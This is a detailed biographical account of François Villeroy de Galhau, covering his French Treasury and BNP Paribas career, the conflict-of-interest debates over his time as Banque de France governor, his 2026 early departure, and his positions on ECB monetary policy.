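# François Villeroy de Galhau: his career from the French Treasury and BNP Paribas to Governor of the Banque de France

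## Training, finance ministry posts and BNP Paribas, up to 2015

François Villeroy de Galhau (born in Strasbourg on 24 February 1959) is a French civil servant and banker who was Governor of the Banque de France from 1 November 2015 to 1 June 2026. Before that he spent about twenty years working for the French state, nearly always in or near the finance ministry, and then twelve years at BNP Paribas, the country's largest bank. His family co-owns the ceramics maker Villeroy & Boch. It has roots in Lorraine and the Saarland, on either side of the Franco-German border, and he speaks fluent German.

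The Banque de France is France's central bank and belongs to the group of euro-area central banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) leads. Its governor sits on the ECB Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the euro area. The governor also chairs the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, and sits on the board of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which central banks own and use to cooperate. Villeroy de Galhau chaired the BIS board from January 2022.

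His career in outline:

- **1982–84:** École nationale d'administration (ENA), then the Inspectorate of Finance
- **1988:** joins the Treasury, the finance ministry department for economic policy, state financing and international financial negotiations
- **1990–93:** European adviser to Pierre Bérégovoy, finance minister and then prime minister
- **1993–97:** further Treasury posts, then financial adviser at France's representation in Brussels
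- **1997–2000:** chief of staff to two finance ministers, Dominique Strauss-Kahn and Christian Sautter
- **2000–03:** head of the tax directorate
- **2003–08:** chairman and chief executive of Cetelem, BNP Paribas's consumer lender
- **2008–11:** head of BNP Paribas's French retail bank
- **December 2011 to spring 2015:** chief operating officer of BNP Paribas for domestic markets
- **April to September 2015:** government assignment on financing business investment
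- **1 November 2015:** takes office as governor
- **1 November 2021:** begins a second six-year term
- **1 June 2026:** leaves early; Emmanuel Moulin succeeds him

Most of these dates come from his official biography, the Banque de France's *François Villeroy de Galhau*. The source for his second term and resignation is the Assemblée nationale (2026) record of Moulin's hearing.

### How a French official rises

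Villeroy de Galhau's early career closely follows a path taken by many senior French officials of his generation. The OECD's speaker profile, *François Villeroy de Galhau*, lists both École polytechnique, the state engineering school, and ENA, which trained the upper civil service until the end of 2021. He attended ENA from 1982 to 1984. The OECD gives no dates for Polytechnique, and the Banque de France's page omits the school.

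ENA students chose their posts in order of their final ranking. Those near the top tended to pick one of a few elite corps, such as the Inspectorate of Finance, the finance ministry's audit corps. New inspectors customarily spend four years on audits and inquiries, which fits the gap between Villeroy de Galhau leaving ENA in 1984 and joining the Treasury in 1988. The work goes well beyond checking accounts. For example, *Mission d'analyse comparative des administrations fiscales* (Gouiffès and Carmona, 1999) summarised the Inspectorate's four-month inquiry in nine developed countries into how each assessed and collected its taxes and what that cost.

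Members of the Inspectorate usually move to one of the ministry's departments and then to a minister's private office, or *cabinet*, a small staff whom the minister picks and who generally leave when the minister does. Working there puts people in their thirties close to decisions that they would otherwise wait years to see, and those who do well often go on to run a directorate. Many then move to a bank or a large company, a step known in French as *pantouflage*. Leigh Thomas of Reuters remarked in 2015 that Villeroy de Galhau, like many of France's senior company executives, had spent his early career in government.

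### From the Africa desk to the minister's office

At the Treasury he worked first on Africa and then on Europe. The Africa post involved real financial work because the Treasury guaranteed the fixed exchange rate between the French franc and the CFA franc, the currency of much of West and Central Africa. But his work on Europe shaped the rest of his career.

In 1990 he became European adviser to Bérégovoy, a Socialist, at the finance ministry, and followed him to the prime minister's office in 1992. Bérégovoy was prime minister for only the last year of the period 1990–93, so accounts that place Villeroy de Galhau in that office throughout are wrong. He held the two posts during the negotiation of the Maastricht treaty, which set the terms for a single European currency, and the referendum of September 1992, in which French voters narrowly approved it.

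After the Socialists lost power in 1993, he returned to the Treasury and then went to Brussels as financial adviser at France's Permanent Representation, in effect its embassy to the European Union. The financial adviser handles the economic issues that go to the EU's finance ministers. According to Thomas, he worked in Brussels on the introduction of the euro.

When the Socialists returned to government in 1997, Strauss-Kahn made Villeroy de Galhau his chief of staff. The *directeur de cabinet* runs the minister's private office and coordinates the ministry's work. EU leaders chose the countries that would adopt the euro in May 1998, and the currency came into being on 1 January 1999. Villeroy de Galhau had already worked on the project as an adviser and negotiator, and he now ran the office of the minister responsible for it in France. It is hard to say how much he personally decided, because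 a chief of staff acts in the minister's name and the official biographies list his posts but not his decisions. When Strauss-Kahn left in 1999, Villeroy de Galhau stayed on under Sautter.

He worked in the private offices of three ministers, Bérégovoy, Strauss-Kahn and Sautter, all Socialists. He was later a member of the Gracques, a centre-left group with many former senior officials.

### The tax reform of 2000 and what came after

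Sautter's few months as minister ended over the organisation of France's tax administration, which was split between two directorates. According to *La Direction Générale des Finances Publiques*, a paper on their later merger, the tax directorate (Direction générale des impôts) calculated and checked the taxes of households and companies, collected some of them, and kept the land register. The public accounting directorate collected the taxes of individuals, paid the state's bills and kept its books, and did the same work for local authorities. The Irish Times' *French taxman promotes revolution to save system* traces the split to Napoleon, who wanted to separate the people who set tax bills from the people who collected the money. Two centuries later the two services still had separate computer systems, and a taxpayer with a problem might have to deal with both.

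In early 1999, a working group of the two directorates had tried to simplify the handling of business taxes but could not agree. The ministry then set up a team to review the whole structure, and on 27 January 2000 it presented a plan to the joint committee of management and unions. Tax staff went on strike in the middle of the income tax season. The government withdrew the plan in March, as a later ministerial answer in the Assemblée nationale confirms, and Sautter resigned.

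Villeroy de Galhau was the minister's chief of staff during the months when the plan was prepared. In February 2000, with the plan public and the protest growing, he took over the tax directorate, one of the two bodies it would have reorganised. That year he gave evidence as the new director general to a parliamentary mission on tax collection. The Assemblée nationale report also lists hearings with Jean Bassères, his counterpart at public accounting, and Laurent Fabius, the new minister.

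He continued to discuss state reform, telling foreign journalists in the interview reported by The Irish Times that the French "often have a poor image when it comes to state reform". In the following years, the directorate made more modest changes than those planned in 2000. It brought its own assessment centres and collection offices closer together so that a taxpayer could have a single contact, but the two directorates remained separate. In *Question écrite n° 16945*, Pascal Terrasse, a deputy in the parliament elected in 2002, complained that the regrouping was proceeding in great disorder and at the expense of the service.

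Two of his publications from these years are about reforming the state. In 2002 he wrote an article for the journal *Sociétal*, "Le changement dans l'État, c'est possible" (change in the state is possible). In 2004, after he had left the ministry, the think tank En temps réel published his 36-page paper *Bercy : la réforme sans le grand soir ?*. Bercy is the finance ministry's site in Paris, and the *grand soir* is the night of revolution in French left-wing lore, so the title means roughly "The finance ministry: reform without an upheaval?"

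A government of the right later merged the two networks anyway. The merger was on the official reform programme from the end of 2007, according to another Assemblée nationale document, and the single directorate dates from 2008. Political opponents had thus found the aim of the failed plan sound enough to take up. The plan had failed in 2000 for lack of staff consent, or of the will to proceed without it. The smaller changes made in between probably helped, though it would be a stretch to credit the merger to a director who had left five years earlier.

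### Twelve years at BNP Paribas

Villeroy de Galhau left the tax directorate in August 2003 and was running a lender by the end of October. Each of his jobs at BNP Paribas was much larger than the one before, according to the company's figures.

| Business | His post | Staff | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetelem (end of 2003) | Chairman and chief executive, 2003–08 | Over 10,000 | €29 billion of loans under management |
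| French Retail Banking (end of 2008) | Head, 2008–11 | 31,000 | 6.1 million individual and private banking clients |
| Domestic Markets (end of 2014) | Chief operating officer, 2011–15 | 70,000 | Over 15 million individual customers |

Cetelem lent money to households, much of it through car dealers and shops, where customers could sign for a loan when buying a car or a household appliance. It also lent directly to the public, issued credit cards, and ran consumer lending for other banks. BNP Paribas' press release on his appointment, *François Villeroy de Galhau Chairman CEO Cetelem*, describes Cetelem as the largest consumer lender in France and in Europe. Villeroy de Galhau was 44 and had never worked in a bank. Bruno Salmon, 54, became chief operating officer under him.

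Cetelem was very profitable. According to BNP Paribas' *Cetelem Group 2003 results*, it made €19.9 billion of new loans that year, more than half of them outside France for the first time, and contributed €427 million to the group's pre-tax profit, a 30% return on the capital the group allotted to it. These results were really the record of Villeroy de Galhau's predecessor, Marc Mangez, since Villeroy de Galhau had been there for only two months of the year. His brief was to keep expanding the business abroad.

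Villeroy de Galhau told Revue Banque, a trade magazine, that buying specialised lenders let a banking group reach people who were not yet its customers, but that there were fewer such lenders to buy in mature countries. When the European Parliament adopted common rules for consumer credit in January 2008, he wrote in the same magazine that French lenders had expanded abroad without waiting for them (Villeroy de Galhau, 2008). He still welcomed the directive as a step towards a single market in retail banking, which he said should help his company grow faster.

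In May 2008 Cetelem's board approved a merger with UCB, the group's specialist mortgage lender, and a new name, BNP Paribas Personal Finance. According to the company's *Rapport du président sur les conditions de préparation et d'organisation des travaux* (2009), Villeroy de Galhau resigned as its head on 3 September, twelve days before Lehman Brothers failed. He then moved to the French branch network.

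French Retail Banking, the group's home business, had 2,200 branches and served individuals, half a million small firms, and 22,000 companies and institutions. BNP Paribas' *2008 Registration Document and Annual Financial Report* shows that group profit fell from €7.8 billion in 2007 to €3.0 billion in 2008. By the time of BNP Paribas' *2014 Registration Document and Annual Financial Report*, Villeroy de Galhau had run the French network for three years and then overseen it for three more. The network had 6.9 million individual customers, about 13% more than in 2008 if the two reports count them the same way, with about 4% fewer staff and 5% fewer branches. These changes were slow for a period in which customers were moving to the internet and the telephone.

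BNP Paribas' *Décision du Conseil d'administration du 1er décembre 2011* (2011) records that Jean-Laurent Bonnafé became *directeur général*, or chief executive, and Villeroy de Galhau became one of three *directeurs généraux délégués* below him, with Philippe Bordenave and Georges Chodron de Courcel. The bank translated the latter title as chief operating officer, and by 2015 two people held it. Press reports sometimes wrongly give Villeroy de Galhau a higher position. Agence Europe's *French ideas to stimulate investment in Europe* (2015) calls him the "former head" of BNP Paribas, and others call him its chief executive. The only company he led as chief executive was Cetelem, with its successor Personal Finance.

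As chief operating officer, he was responsible for corporate social responsibility and Domestic Markets. Domestic Markets included the retail banks in France, Italy, Belgium and Luxembourg, along with vehicle leasing, equipment leasing and online savings, and employed well over a third of the group's 188,000 people. In 2013 it launched Hello bank!, a bank for smartphones and tablets that had nearly 800,000 customers in four countries by the end of 2014. Low interest rates were reducing lenders' margins by then, but Domestic Markets increased its revenue, kept its costs flat and earned €3.4 billion before tax in 2014, as Bonnafé explained in EuroBusiness Media's *Interview with CEO Jean-Laurent Bonnafé FY 2014 results*. The group made a net profit of only €157 million that year because of its settlement with the US authorities over dollar transactions.

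The Vatican's publishing house issued his essay on finance and Christian ethics in 1994, and he continued to write while at the bank. His textbook with Jean-Claude Prager, *Dix-huit leçons sur la politique économique* (eighteen lessons on economic policy), was published in 2003 and again in a new edition in 2006, with a foreword by Michel Pébereau, who chaired BNP Paribas until December 2011. *François Villeroy de Galhau*, a profile by the think tank Bruegel, highlights the textbook and *L'espérance d'un Européen* (a European's hope), which he published in October 2014, six months before he left the bank.

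### The 2015 report on business investment

On 29 April 2015 Prime Minister Manuel Valls asked Villeroy de Galhau to study the financing of business investment. The stated purpose was to make sure that companies, especially smaller ones, got the full benefit of low interest rates. Thomas immediately reported another interpretation, that a spell of public service might soften objections if President François Hollande, who had called finance his enemy during his election campaign, wanted to put a commercial banker in charge of the central bank. Also on 29 April, BNP Paribas (2015) announced that Thierry Laborde would take over Domestic Markets from 4 May. Laborde had also succeeded Villeroy de Galhau as chief executive of Personal Finance in 2008.

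Sources disagree on when he delivered the report, partly because there are two versions. Agence Europe says that the government received it on Wednesday 26 August 2015. Villeroy de Galhau and his colleagues labelled their August text an interim report and dated the final version September 2015. Some online biographies give 26 September, a Saturday, which looks like a mistake for 26 August. The final version does not settle the date, since it still contains a sentence promising a definitive report in the autumn.

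Villeroy de Galhau, Guerin and Hautier (2015), in *Le financement de l'investissement des entreprises*, drew on more than 120 meetings with company heads, economists, regulators, financiers and trade unionists. They first played down the problem, noting that French companies had invested 23.1% of their value added in 2014, above the average of 21.4% since 1980, and that investment had held up better through the crisis than in Germany. The weakness was that companies invested a lot in construction and too little in machinery and innovation. The main remedies were economic, such as better growth prospects and more stable rules, with finance second.

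Where finance did matter, the argument rested on three reasonable but conflicting demands, which the report calls a triangle. Companies needed to make riskier investments, in software, research and new firms, for which a bank can take little security. Savers had plenty of money but wanted it safe. Regulators, after the crisis, wanted a safer financial system. An economy that is catching up can be financed with ordinary bank loans, but one that depends on invention needs more share capital, which cautious savers and tightly regulated banks and insurers will not readily supply.

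The ten recommendations follow from this. Three were for France:

- easier credit for very small firms, especially for day-to-day cash needs;
- more long-term finance for working capital;
- a shift of life insurance savings, then €1,600 billion, towards shares, through a type of policy called Euro-croissance.

The other seven proposals were European or international. They included revising Solvency II, the EU capital rules that discouraged insurers from holding riskier assets, and making securitisation, the bundling of loans into bonds that investors can buy, safer. The report also called for stronger European supervision of financial markets and a new international body to measure the economic effects of bank regulation. It proposed renaming the European Commission's planned "capital markets union" the "financing and investment union". The euro area was saving over €200 billion a year more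 than it invested, while German savings failed to reach Italian and Spanish firms that could have used them. According to the report, it made little sense to push Europe from 20% market finance towards the American 75%. The aim was to give companies more choice and let savings cross borders.

The passage on French banks deserves a more sceptical reading, because Villeroy de Galhau had spent the previous six and a half years in charge of one of the networks that firms were complaining about. He mentions his years as a retail banker in the introduction, as experience that he drew on. He describes many firms' complaints as a "persistent misunderstanding", although he tells the banks to take them seriously and act. The figures may well support his view, since bank credit to companies had grown by 7% since the end of 2008, at some of the lowest interest rates in Europe. He also had experience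 in tax, but he made no proposals on it, writing that the subject needed a study of its own and that the short-term priority was to leave the rules alone.

It is hard to attribute any law or European rule to this report. The Commission kept its own name for the project. Some ten years later it launched a plan for a "savings and investment union", which sounds much like what Villeroy de Galhau had asked for. In a committee discussion in the Assemblée nationale, however, that plan was traced to two 2024 reports, one by the former ECB president Mario Draghi and the other by Christian Noyer, his predecessor at the Banque de France. One can say little more than that Villeroy de Galhau was an early advocate of an idea in wide circulation.

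The assignment quickly advanced Villeroy de Galhau's career. On 8 September 2015, thirteen days after the interim report was submitted, Hollande announced that he would nominate him to succeed Noyer, according to Central Banking's *Former COO of BNP nominated as Banque de France governor*. In an open letter, nearly 150 economists objected to his years at BNP Paribas. Gajdos (2015) discussed the letter a week later in *Vous avez dit « conflit d'intérêts » ?*.

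## Appointment in 2015, reappointment in 2021 and early departure in 2026

The president appoints the governor by decree in the Council of Ministers for a six-year term, renewable once. Under Article 13 of the Constitution, the finance committees of both houses of parliament first question the nominee and vote, and together they can block the appointment. Villeroy de Galhau went through this procedure in 2015, when Hollande nominated him, and again in 2021. His resignation in 2026 led to a vote on his successor. The argument in 2015 was about his independence from the banks, but by 2026 it was mostly about whether a governor would be independent of the government.

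### How parliament votes on a governor

Each committee hears the nominee separately, then votes by secret ballot without the nominee present. The committees count their ballots at the same time and combine the results. The president must drop the nomination if at least three-fifths of the votes, excluding blank and spoiled ballots, are against it.

A nominee therefore does not need a majority. On 20 May 2026 the committees voted on Emmanuel Moulin, whom President Emmanuel Macron had chosen to succeed Villeroy de Galhau:

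| Finance committee | For | Against | Valid votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblée nationale | 25 | 46 | 71 |
| Sénat | 27 | 12 | 39 |
| Both | 52 | 58 | 110 |

The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des finances, de l'économie générale et du contrôle budgétaire* (2026) records the deputies' votes. *Banque de France, a painful OK for the appointment of Emmanuel Moulin* (Sorrentino, 2026) gives the joint totals. The Senate figures are the joint totals minus the deputies' votes.

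Moulin lost the combined committee vote 58 to 52 but still got the job, because a veto required 66 votes. Almost 65% of the deputies' valid votes were against him, enough for a veto if only their committee had voted. The Senate committee's votes prevented one, but the nomination would have failed if eight of the 27 senators who supported him had voted against him. Central Banking's *French lawmakers confirm Moulin as next BdF governor* wrongly gives 58 to 52 as the result in the Senate alone.

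The Constitution has provided for these hearings since 2008, but the law needed to apply the rule came later. At Noyer's hearing in 2009, when his first term was ending, the deputies could question him but could not vote, according to the Assemblée nationale record. Villeroy de Galhau therefore seems to have been the first governor on whom the committees voted.

### The argument over BNP Paribas in 2015

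The first objections came four months before the nomination. On 4 May 2015, less than a week after Valls gave Villeroy de Galhau the investment assignment, Lefebvre Haussmann, Tejas and Rouchy, the heads of three unions in the CGT confederation, wrote to Hollande about press reports that Villeroy de Galhau might become governor. They took no position on his competence, but argued that the Banque de France's main strength was its independence and that putting a senior BNP Paribas executive in charge would be as clear a conflict of interest as one could find.

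Hollande nevertheless preferred him to Benoît Cœuré, a member of the ECB's executive board, according to Agence Europe's *François Villeroy de Galhau proposed as Governor of Bank of France* (2015). The economists' open letter appeared in *Le Monde* a week later. The signatories, who included Thomas Piketty, known for his work on inequality, accepted that Villeroy de Galhau was an expert on banking. But they called it "totally illusory" to claim that someone could serve the banking industry and then supervise it impartially a few months later, as translated in Newstalk's *Row escalates over French Central Bank appointment* (2015). They also thought Hollande had chosen a member of the elite civil service over better candidates.

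His supporters pointed out that Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, and Mario Draghi, then president of the ECB, had both worked for Goldman Sachs. The comparison is limited because BNP Paribas was the largest bank in France, while Goldman Sachs was not the largest in either man's home country.

Three former governors, Jean-Claude Trichet, Jacques de Larosière and Michel Camdessus, wrote to Villeroy de Galhau on 17 September. They saw nothing to prevent him from doing the job "with full competence and independence", according to East & Partners' *Former Bank Of France governors support new hire* (2015). All three had earlier run the Treasury, and Trichet was running it when Villeroy de Galhau joined. Their letter was good evidence of his standing among senior officials, but it was unlikely to persuade anyone who thought those officials favoured one another.

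Villeroy de Galhau wrote to parliament that he would give up his deferred pay from BNP Paribas and get rid of all his bank shares, according to Pattanaik (2015), *French central bank spat shows Hollande's tin ear*. He also promised to take no part for two years in decisions specifically about BNP Paribas. At his hearing on 29 September, he called the question of independence "legitimate" and guaranteed there would never be a conflict of interest, according to ForexLive's *Francois Villeroy de Galhau will take over as Bank of France head*.

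Cœuré said publicly on 18 September that France was behind the times in how it filled top posts in its public institutions, and that the process should be more transparent. He was not a neutral critic, as he had just been passed over for governor. Pattanaik considered Villeroy de Galhau well qualified but agreed with Cœuré, and blamed Hollande for misreading the public mood.

Parliament looked into the dispute. The Sénat (2015) record lists a separate session on the appointment, with four outside witnesses, including Trichet and the economist Jézabel Couppey-Soubeyran, before the senators heard the nominee. Both committees voted, and the deputies' opinion was favourable. The Council of Ministers appointed Villeroy de Galhau on 30 September, the day after his hearing in the Assemblée nationale.

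### Gajdos's objection, and how it held up

Gajdos, an economist at the French research organisation CNRS, thought that the undertakings, including the sale of shares, did not address the real problem. He worried that Villeroy de Galhau might be too accommodating to banks without noticing it, not that he would deliberately do favours for his old employer. An industry can "capture" its regulator with bribes or the prospect of a well-paid job later, but also with no improper motive on either side. Someone who has spent twelve years in senior banking posts has probably absorbed the culture of the business and made friends there.

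His evidence was a 2014 working paper by Dennis Veltrop and Jakob de Haan of the Dutch central bank, who surveyed 254 people working in financial supervision in the Netherlands. Those who had worked longer in the financial sector identified with it more, and those who identified with it more performed worse at supervision. This supports Gajdos's mechanism, but a survey can show only that these things are correlated. It is also weak evidence about any one person, least of all the head of an authority, whose decisions are far more visible than those of the staff.

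Gajdos concluded that nobody could be sure whether Villeroy de Galhau would be too lenient, and that this doubt alone would weaken the central bank. This argument would rule out almost anyone with a long career in banking, whatever they do afterwards, but Gajdos was right about the gap in the undertakings. Villeroy de Galhau's recusal covered only decisions about BNP Paribas individually, and only for two of his more than ten years in office. It did not cover rules for banks in general, in which BNP Paribas, as the country's largest bank, has a great deal at stake.

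His conduct on those general questions is therefore the most useful test. Fines are a poor test because a separate ACPR sanctions committee, which does not include the governor, decides on them. Three other cases are more informative.

In September 2021 several national supervisors wrote to the European Commission asking it to respect the letter and the spirit of Basel III, the international agreement on how much capital banks must hold. Villeroy de Galhau did not sign. A month later he told deputies that he agreed with the substance, but that writing before the Commission had published its proposal could look like a vote of no confidence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des finances, de l'économie générale et du contrôle budgétaire*, 2021). At the same hearing he dismissed the banks' main argument, that the rules would reduce lending, and said that not one euro of credit would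 disappear because of them, which suggests that he did not withhold his signature as a favour to the banks.

French banks charge customers when, for example, a payment fails for lack of funds. By the end of 2020 they were capping these charges for 3.8 million financially vulnerable people, and the charges had fallen by 18% since 2018. The number of people with a special low-cost account package had risen from about 300,000 to 600,000. Villeroy de Galhau cited these results as proof that he had kept his promise to be independent of private interests. The CGT, a trade union, disagreed, complaining in *François Villeroy de Galhau reste gouverneur de la Banque de France* (2021) that he had preferred not to compel the banks to cap the fees. He had relied largely on pressing banks to promote the package, and in 2021 he had no new numerical target for it. The results were real, but a governor who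 was tougher on banks might have achieved more.

France caps most home loans at 25 years and monthly repayments at 35% of the borrower's income. The government later backed a bill meant to loosen these limits by changing how the council responsible for them works. Villeroy de Galhau opposed it, according to Philippe Brun, the Socialist deputy who led the questioning of Moulin in 2026. The change would have suited the banks as well as the government, because looser limits would have let banks lend more.

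The CGT's other complaints included the transfer of 24,000 accounts belonging to Banque de France staff and pensioners to Crédit Agricole for little or nothing in return. Although the union wrote its 2021 statement to show that it had been right in 2015, none of the complaints in it is about favouring BNP Paribas in particular.

None of this refutes Gajdos, who was talking about a leaning that the person himself may not notice. Detecting it would require knowing what a governor without a banking past would have done. But Villeroy de Galhau's record does not suggest that he simply took the industry's side, and the economists' prediction that he could not supervise banks impartially looks too strong.

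### Reappointment in 2021

Macron proposed a second term for Villeroy de Galhau in October 2021. The deputies heard him on 20 October and voted 39 to 7 in favour, with one blank or spoiled ballot. The senators also held a hearing and a vote (Sénat, 2021), and the Council of Ministers confirmed the reappointment on 27 October.

The scrutiny was somewhat more thorough than in 2015. The deputies had appointed one of their colleagues, Véronique Louwagie, to lead the examination, and she sent Villeroy de Galhau written questions in advance. He also had a record to defend, and reminded the committee that he had appeared before it fourteen times during his first term. Most speakers praised the Banque de France's work during the Covid crisis, and Louwagie recommended a second term.

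The objections came from the left. Éric Coquerel of La France insoumise opposed the 22% cut in the Banque de France's staff and the closure of about a hundred of its sites. He also said that Villeroy de Galhau's positions were simply those of Macron's majority, and asked who was influencing whom. The governor had said that the French paid too much tax and that the state should reduce its debt by spending less. In his book *Retrouver confiance en l'économie* (restoring confidence in the economy), published that February, he had written that France would eventually have to reform unemployment insurance and pensions. Jean-Paul Dufrègne, a Communist, sarcastically congratulated the governor on his contribution to the government's publicity campaign about the debt.

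Villeroy de Galhau replied that the Banque de France did not phone the government for its view before taking a position. He said the two sometimes agreed, and that this was no reason to keep quiet. He had also publicly disagreed with ministers, but he declined to list the occasions. The example that came up at the hearing was a small difference in growth forecasts for 2022, with the Banque de France at 3.7% and the government at 4%. When deputies asked how fast public spending should be allowed to grow, he refused to give a figure, because that was for elected politicians to decide.

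By arguing publicly for spending cuts and pension reform, Villeroy de Galhau took a side on questions that divide the parties, even if he arrived at his opinions by himself. His critics could reasonably object to that, though it was perhaps not the objection they were making. It would be hard to show that he was taking orders, and his views on public spending were consistent with what he had written about reforming the state long before Macron took office.

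### Resignation in 2026

On 9 February 2026 Villeroy de Galhau announced that he would step down at the beginning of June, 17 months before his term was due to end on 31 October 2027. He was going to chair the Fondation Apprentis d'Auteuil, a large French charity for children and teenagers in difficulty. According to the Banque de France's *Message de François Villeroy de Galhau* (2026), the foundation helps more than 40,000 young people a year and has over 8,000 employees and 430 establishments. The Banque de France's General Council, its governing board, had approved the move three days before the announcement.

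In an interview with *Les Echos*, published by the Banque de France (2026), he explained that he had long wanted to do something in the social field after the central bank. Jean-Marc Sauvé, the foundation's chairman since 2018, approached him in the autumn of 2025 about taking over the unpaid post. Villeroy de Galhau added that by June he would have finished the Banque de France's strategic plan, a G7 meeting and his annual letter to the president.

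Many observers saw another motive. France was due to elect a president in April 2027, and polls suggested that the far right could win. If Villeroy de Galhau had served his full term, the winner would have chosen the next governor within months of taking office. By leaving early, he gave that choice to Macron. Mealha's *French central bank governor quits and leaves Macron to pick successor* reported that unnamed analysts saw the timing as a calculated effort to protect the institution. Sorrentino linked the change of governor to two earlier Macron appointments, Richard Ferrand as head of the Constitutional Council and Amélie de Montchalin, a former minister, as head of the national audit court. Free Malaysia Today's *French MPs back Macron's associate to run Bank of France* (2026) also reported the accusation that Macron was installing allies to shield institutions from the far right.

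Moulin's six-year term should run until about the end of May 2032, just after the next presidential term ends. Whatever the motive, the president elected in 2027 will not appoint a governor during that presidential term if both terms run in full.

His motive is harder to judge. When *Les Echos* asked how far the rise of the far-right Rassemblement national had influenced him, Villeroy de Galhau answered that no one had asked him to leave and that he would have refused if they had. This did not fully answer the question, though he added that the decision was personal. He was more direct in a May interview with *Le Figaro*, available as the Banque de France's *Nous transférons la charge de la dette et des retraites à nos enfants* (2026), saying that the timetable was Sauvé's and "in no way" political. Sauvé's term ended on 28 May, and the foundation could not renew or extend it. Villeroy de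 Galhau planned to start on 2 June.

This timetable explains why he left in June 2026 rather than, say, the following winter. Wanting the job is enough to explain why he was willing to cut his term short, since a vacancy like this one might not have come up again for years. He must have known what his departure would allow Macron to do, but the timing is the only evidence that this was why he left.

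He also planned to do other public-interest work, especially in financial education, for which he had just become France's "ambassador" in a European Commission initiative.

### The comparison with Moulin

Moulin had been secretary general of the Élysée, the president's most senior aide, until 6 May, two weeks before his hearings. Before that he had headed the Treasury and run the private offices of a finance minister and a prime minister, all under Macron. Coquerel, who by then chaired the Assembly's finance committee, announced that he would vote against Moulin and referred to Villeroy de Galhau in explaining why.

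Coquerel said Villeroy de Galhau had also been a minister's chief of staff and the head of a finance ministry directorate, but noted three differences: he had not served the executive that appointed him, more than ten years had passed between his ministry posts and the Banque de France, and he had not been the closest aide of the president who nominated him.

All three points are correct, although Coquerel left out the few months in 2015 when Villeroy de Galhau worked on a report for Hollande's prime minister. The comparison is still striking from a deputy who had voted against Villeroy de Galhau in 2021 for sounding like the government. Coquerel did not withdraw that criticism. He was comparing the two men's careers before they became governor, and on that measure Villeroy de Galhau was clearly further from the president.

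Moulin replied that Coquerel had forgotten BNP Paribas. He said deputies had worried a great deal in 2015 about Villeroy de Galhau's past at the bank, yet nobody could now claim that he had not been independent. Moulin argued that a governor demonstrates independence over time, a view that helped his own case because he was asking for the same benefit of the doubt. Coquerel answered that it was not really the same kind of dependence.

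Brun then asked Moulin how he would handle his conflict of interest, since Villeroy de Galhau had dealt with his own by recusing himself. Moulin said that recusal was meant for private interests and did not really work between two public institutions, but that he would follow the advice of the Banque de France's ethics officer. His objection was reasonable, because a governor can withdraw from discussions about a former employer but has to discuss the government's economic policy all year round.

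## His part in euro-area monetary policy on the ECB Governing Council

Villeroy de Galhau helped set interest rates for the whole euro area as one of about 25 members of the Governing Council. His speeches and interviews show his views fairly well, but members rarely disclosed who had argued for what, so any estimate of his influence on the decisions is mostly guesswork.

### How the Council decides

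According to the ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014), updated in January 2026, the Council consists of the six members of the ECB's executive board and the governors of the 21 national central banks. Board members can always vote, while the governors have taken monthly turns since 2015. The governors of the five largest countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands) share four votes, and the other 16 governors share 11. Under the ECB's calendar, the French governor could vote in nine months of 2025 and ten of 2026.

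Missing a vote has limited effect, because every governor attends and may speak, and the Council takes most decisions by consensus. But consensus also leaves outsiders with little evidence of what each governor thinks. The ECB publishes an account of each monetary policy meeting, which typically refers to "some members" or "a large majority" and names only the people presenting the analysis and proposals. Outsiders therefore have to rely on governors' public remarks, which may be tactful, or on leaks, which may come from someone who favours one side of the argument. When Villeroy de Galhau announced his departure, ECB president Christine Lagarde praised the "realism" he had brought to the discussions but gave no example (Lagarde, 2026, *Statement from Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank*).

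### Against more bond purchases in 2019

When he took office, he supported the ECB's unconventional policies, which included buying bonds to lower long-term interest rates and charging banks for the money they deposited with the central bank. In February 2016, prices in the euro area were 0.2% lower than a year earlier. Villeroy de Galhau told deputies that the measures taken since June 2014 would add one percentage point in total to inflation over 2015–17, and about as much to growth, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. François Villeroy de Galhau* (2016). The estimate came from the central banks carrying out the policy. He saw no financial bubble but said side effects needed watching.

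By September 2019 the economy was slowing again. Inflation was 1.0%, and ECB staff expected it to reach only 1.5% in 2021, short of the ECB's aim of just under 2%. On 12 September the Council cut the rate on bank deposits from −0.4% to −0.5% and promised to keep rates low until the inflation outlook had recovered. It also restarted bond purchases, at €20 billion a month with no end date.

Villeroy de Galhau supported the rate cut and the promise but opposed the purchases. Bond purchases work partly by reducing the term premium, the extra return investors want for lending over a long period. Thomas and Koranyi (2019) reported for Reuters that he thought more purchases were unnecessary "right now" because long-term rates and term premia were already very low. The yield on ten-year German government bonds was about −0.7%. According to the ECB's *Account of the monetary policy meeting* (2019),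 the majority thought there might still be some room to lower term premia. They also wanted to show determination, and some worried that long-term rates would rise again if the ECB did too little.

Bloomberg's *Draghi Faced Unprecedented ECB Revolt as Core Europe Resisted QE*, citing unnamed officials, lists the German, Dutch, Austrian and Estonian governors among the other opponents, along with Cœuré, whom Hollande had passed over for the Banque de France. Germany, France and the Netherlands together made up about half of the euro area's economy. Draghi, then ECB president, did not call a vote because he considered the majority clear. Villeroy de Galhau could not have voted anyway, because September was one of his months without a vote.

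He made his disagreement public on 24 September, a day after Draghi had complained about colleagues who publicly criticised ECB decisions. By 11 October he was telling Reuters that the argument was "behind us" and that the Council had decided legitimately (Thomas and Protard, 2019).

The purchases went ahead in November, and the pandemic arrived too soon afterwards for anyone to tell whether they were needed. One of the opponents' main arguments, that the ECB should save bond purchases for an emergency, looks weaker in hindsight because the ECB was able to buy far more when the pandemic came.

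In *A central banker's lessons from a fragmented decade* (2026), an article for *The Economist*, Villeroy de Galhau called bond purchases and similar tools "remarkably effective" and found negative interest rates and long-dated promises about future rates "less convincing". In 2019, however, he had opposed the purchases while supporting a more negative rate and a stronger promise. He had objected only to the timing of the purchases, so his earlier position does not quite contradict his later one, but he seems to have changed his mind about negative rates.

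### The pandemic programme of March 2020

Six months later he backed bond purchases on a much larger scale. By 18 March 2020 nearly every euro-area country was in lockdown, and the main index of euro-area shares had fallen almost 40% in four weeks. Borrowing costs were rising for governments and companies just as they needed more money. The Council met by teleconference that evening and launched the pandemic emergency purchase programme (PEPP), which was to buy €750 billion of public and private debt by the end of the year, on top of the €120 billion agreed a week earlier. The ECB later raised the programme's limit to €1,850 billion.

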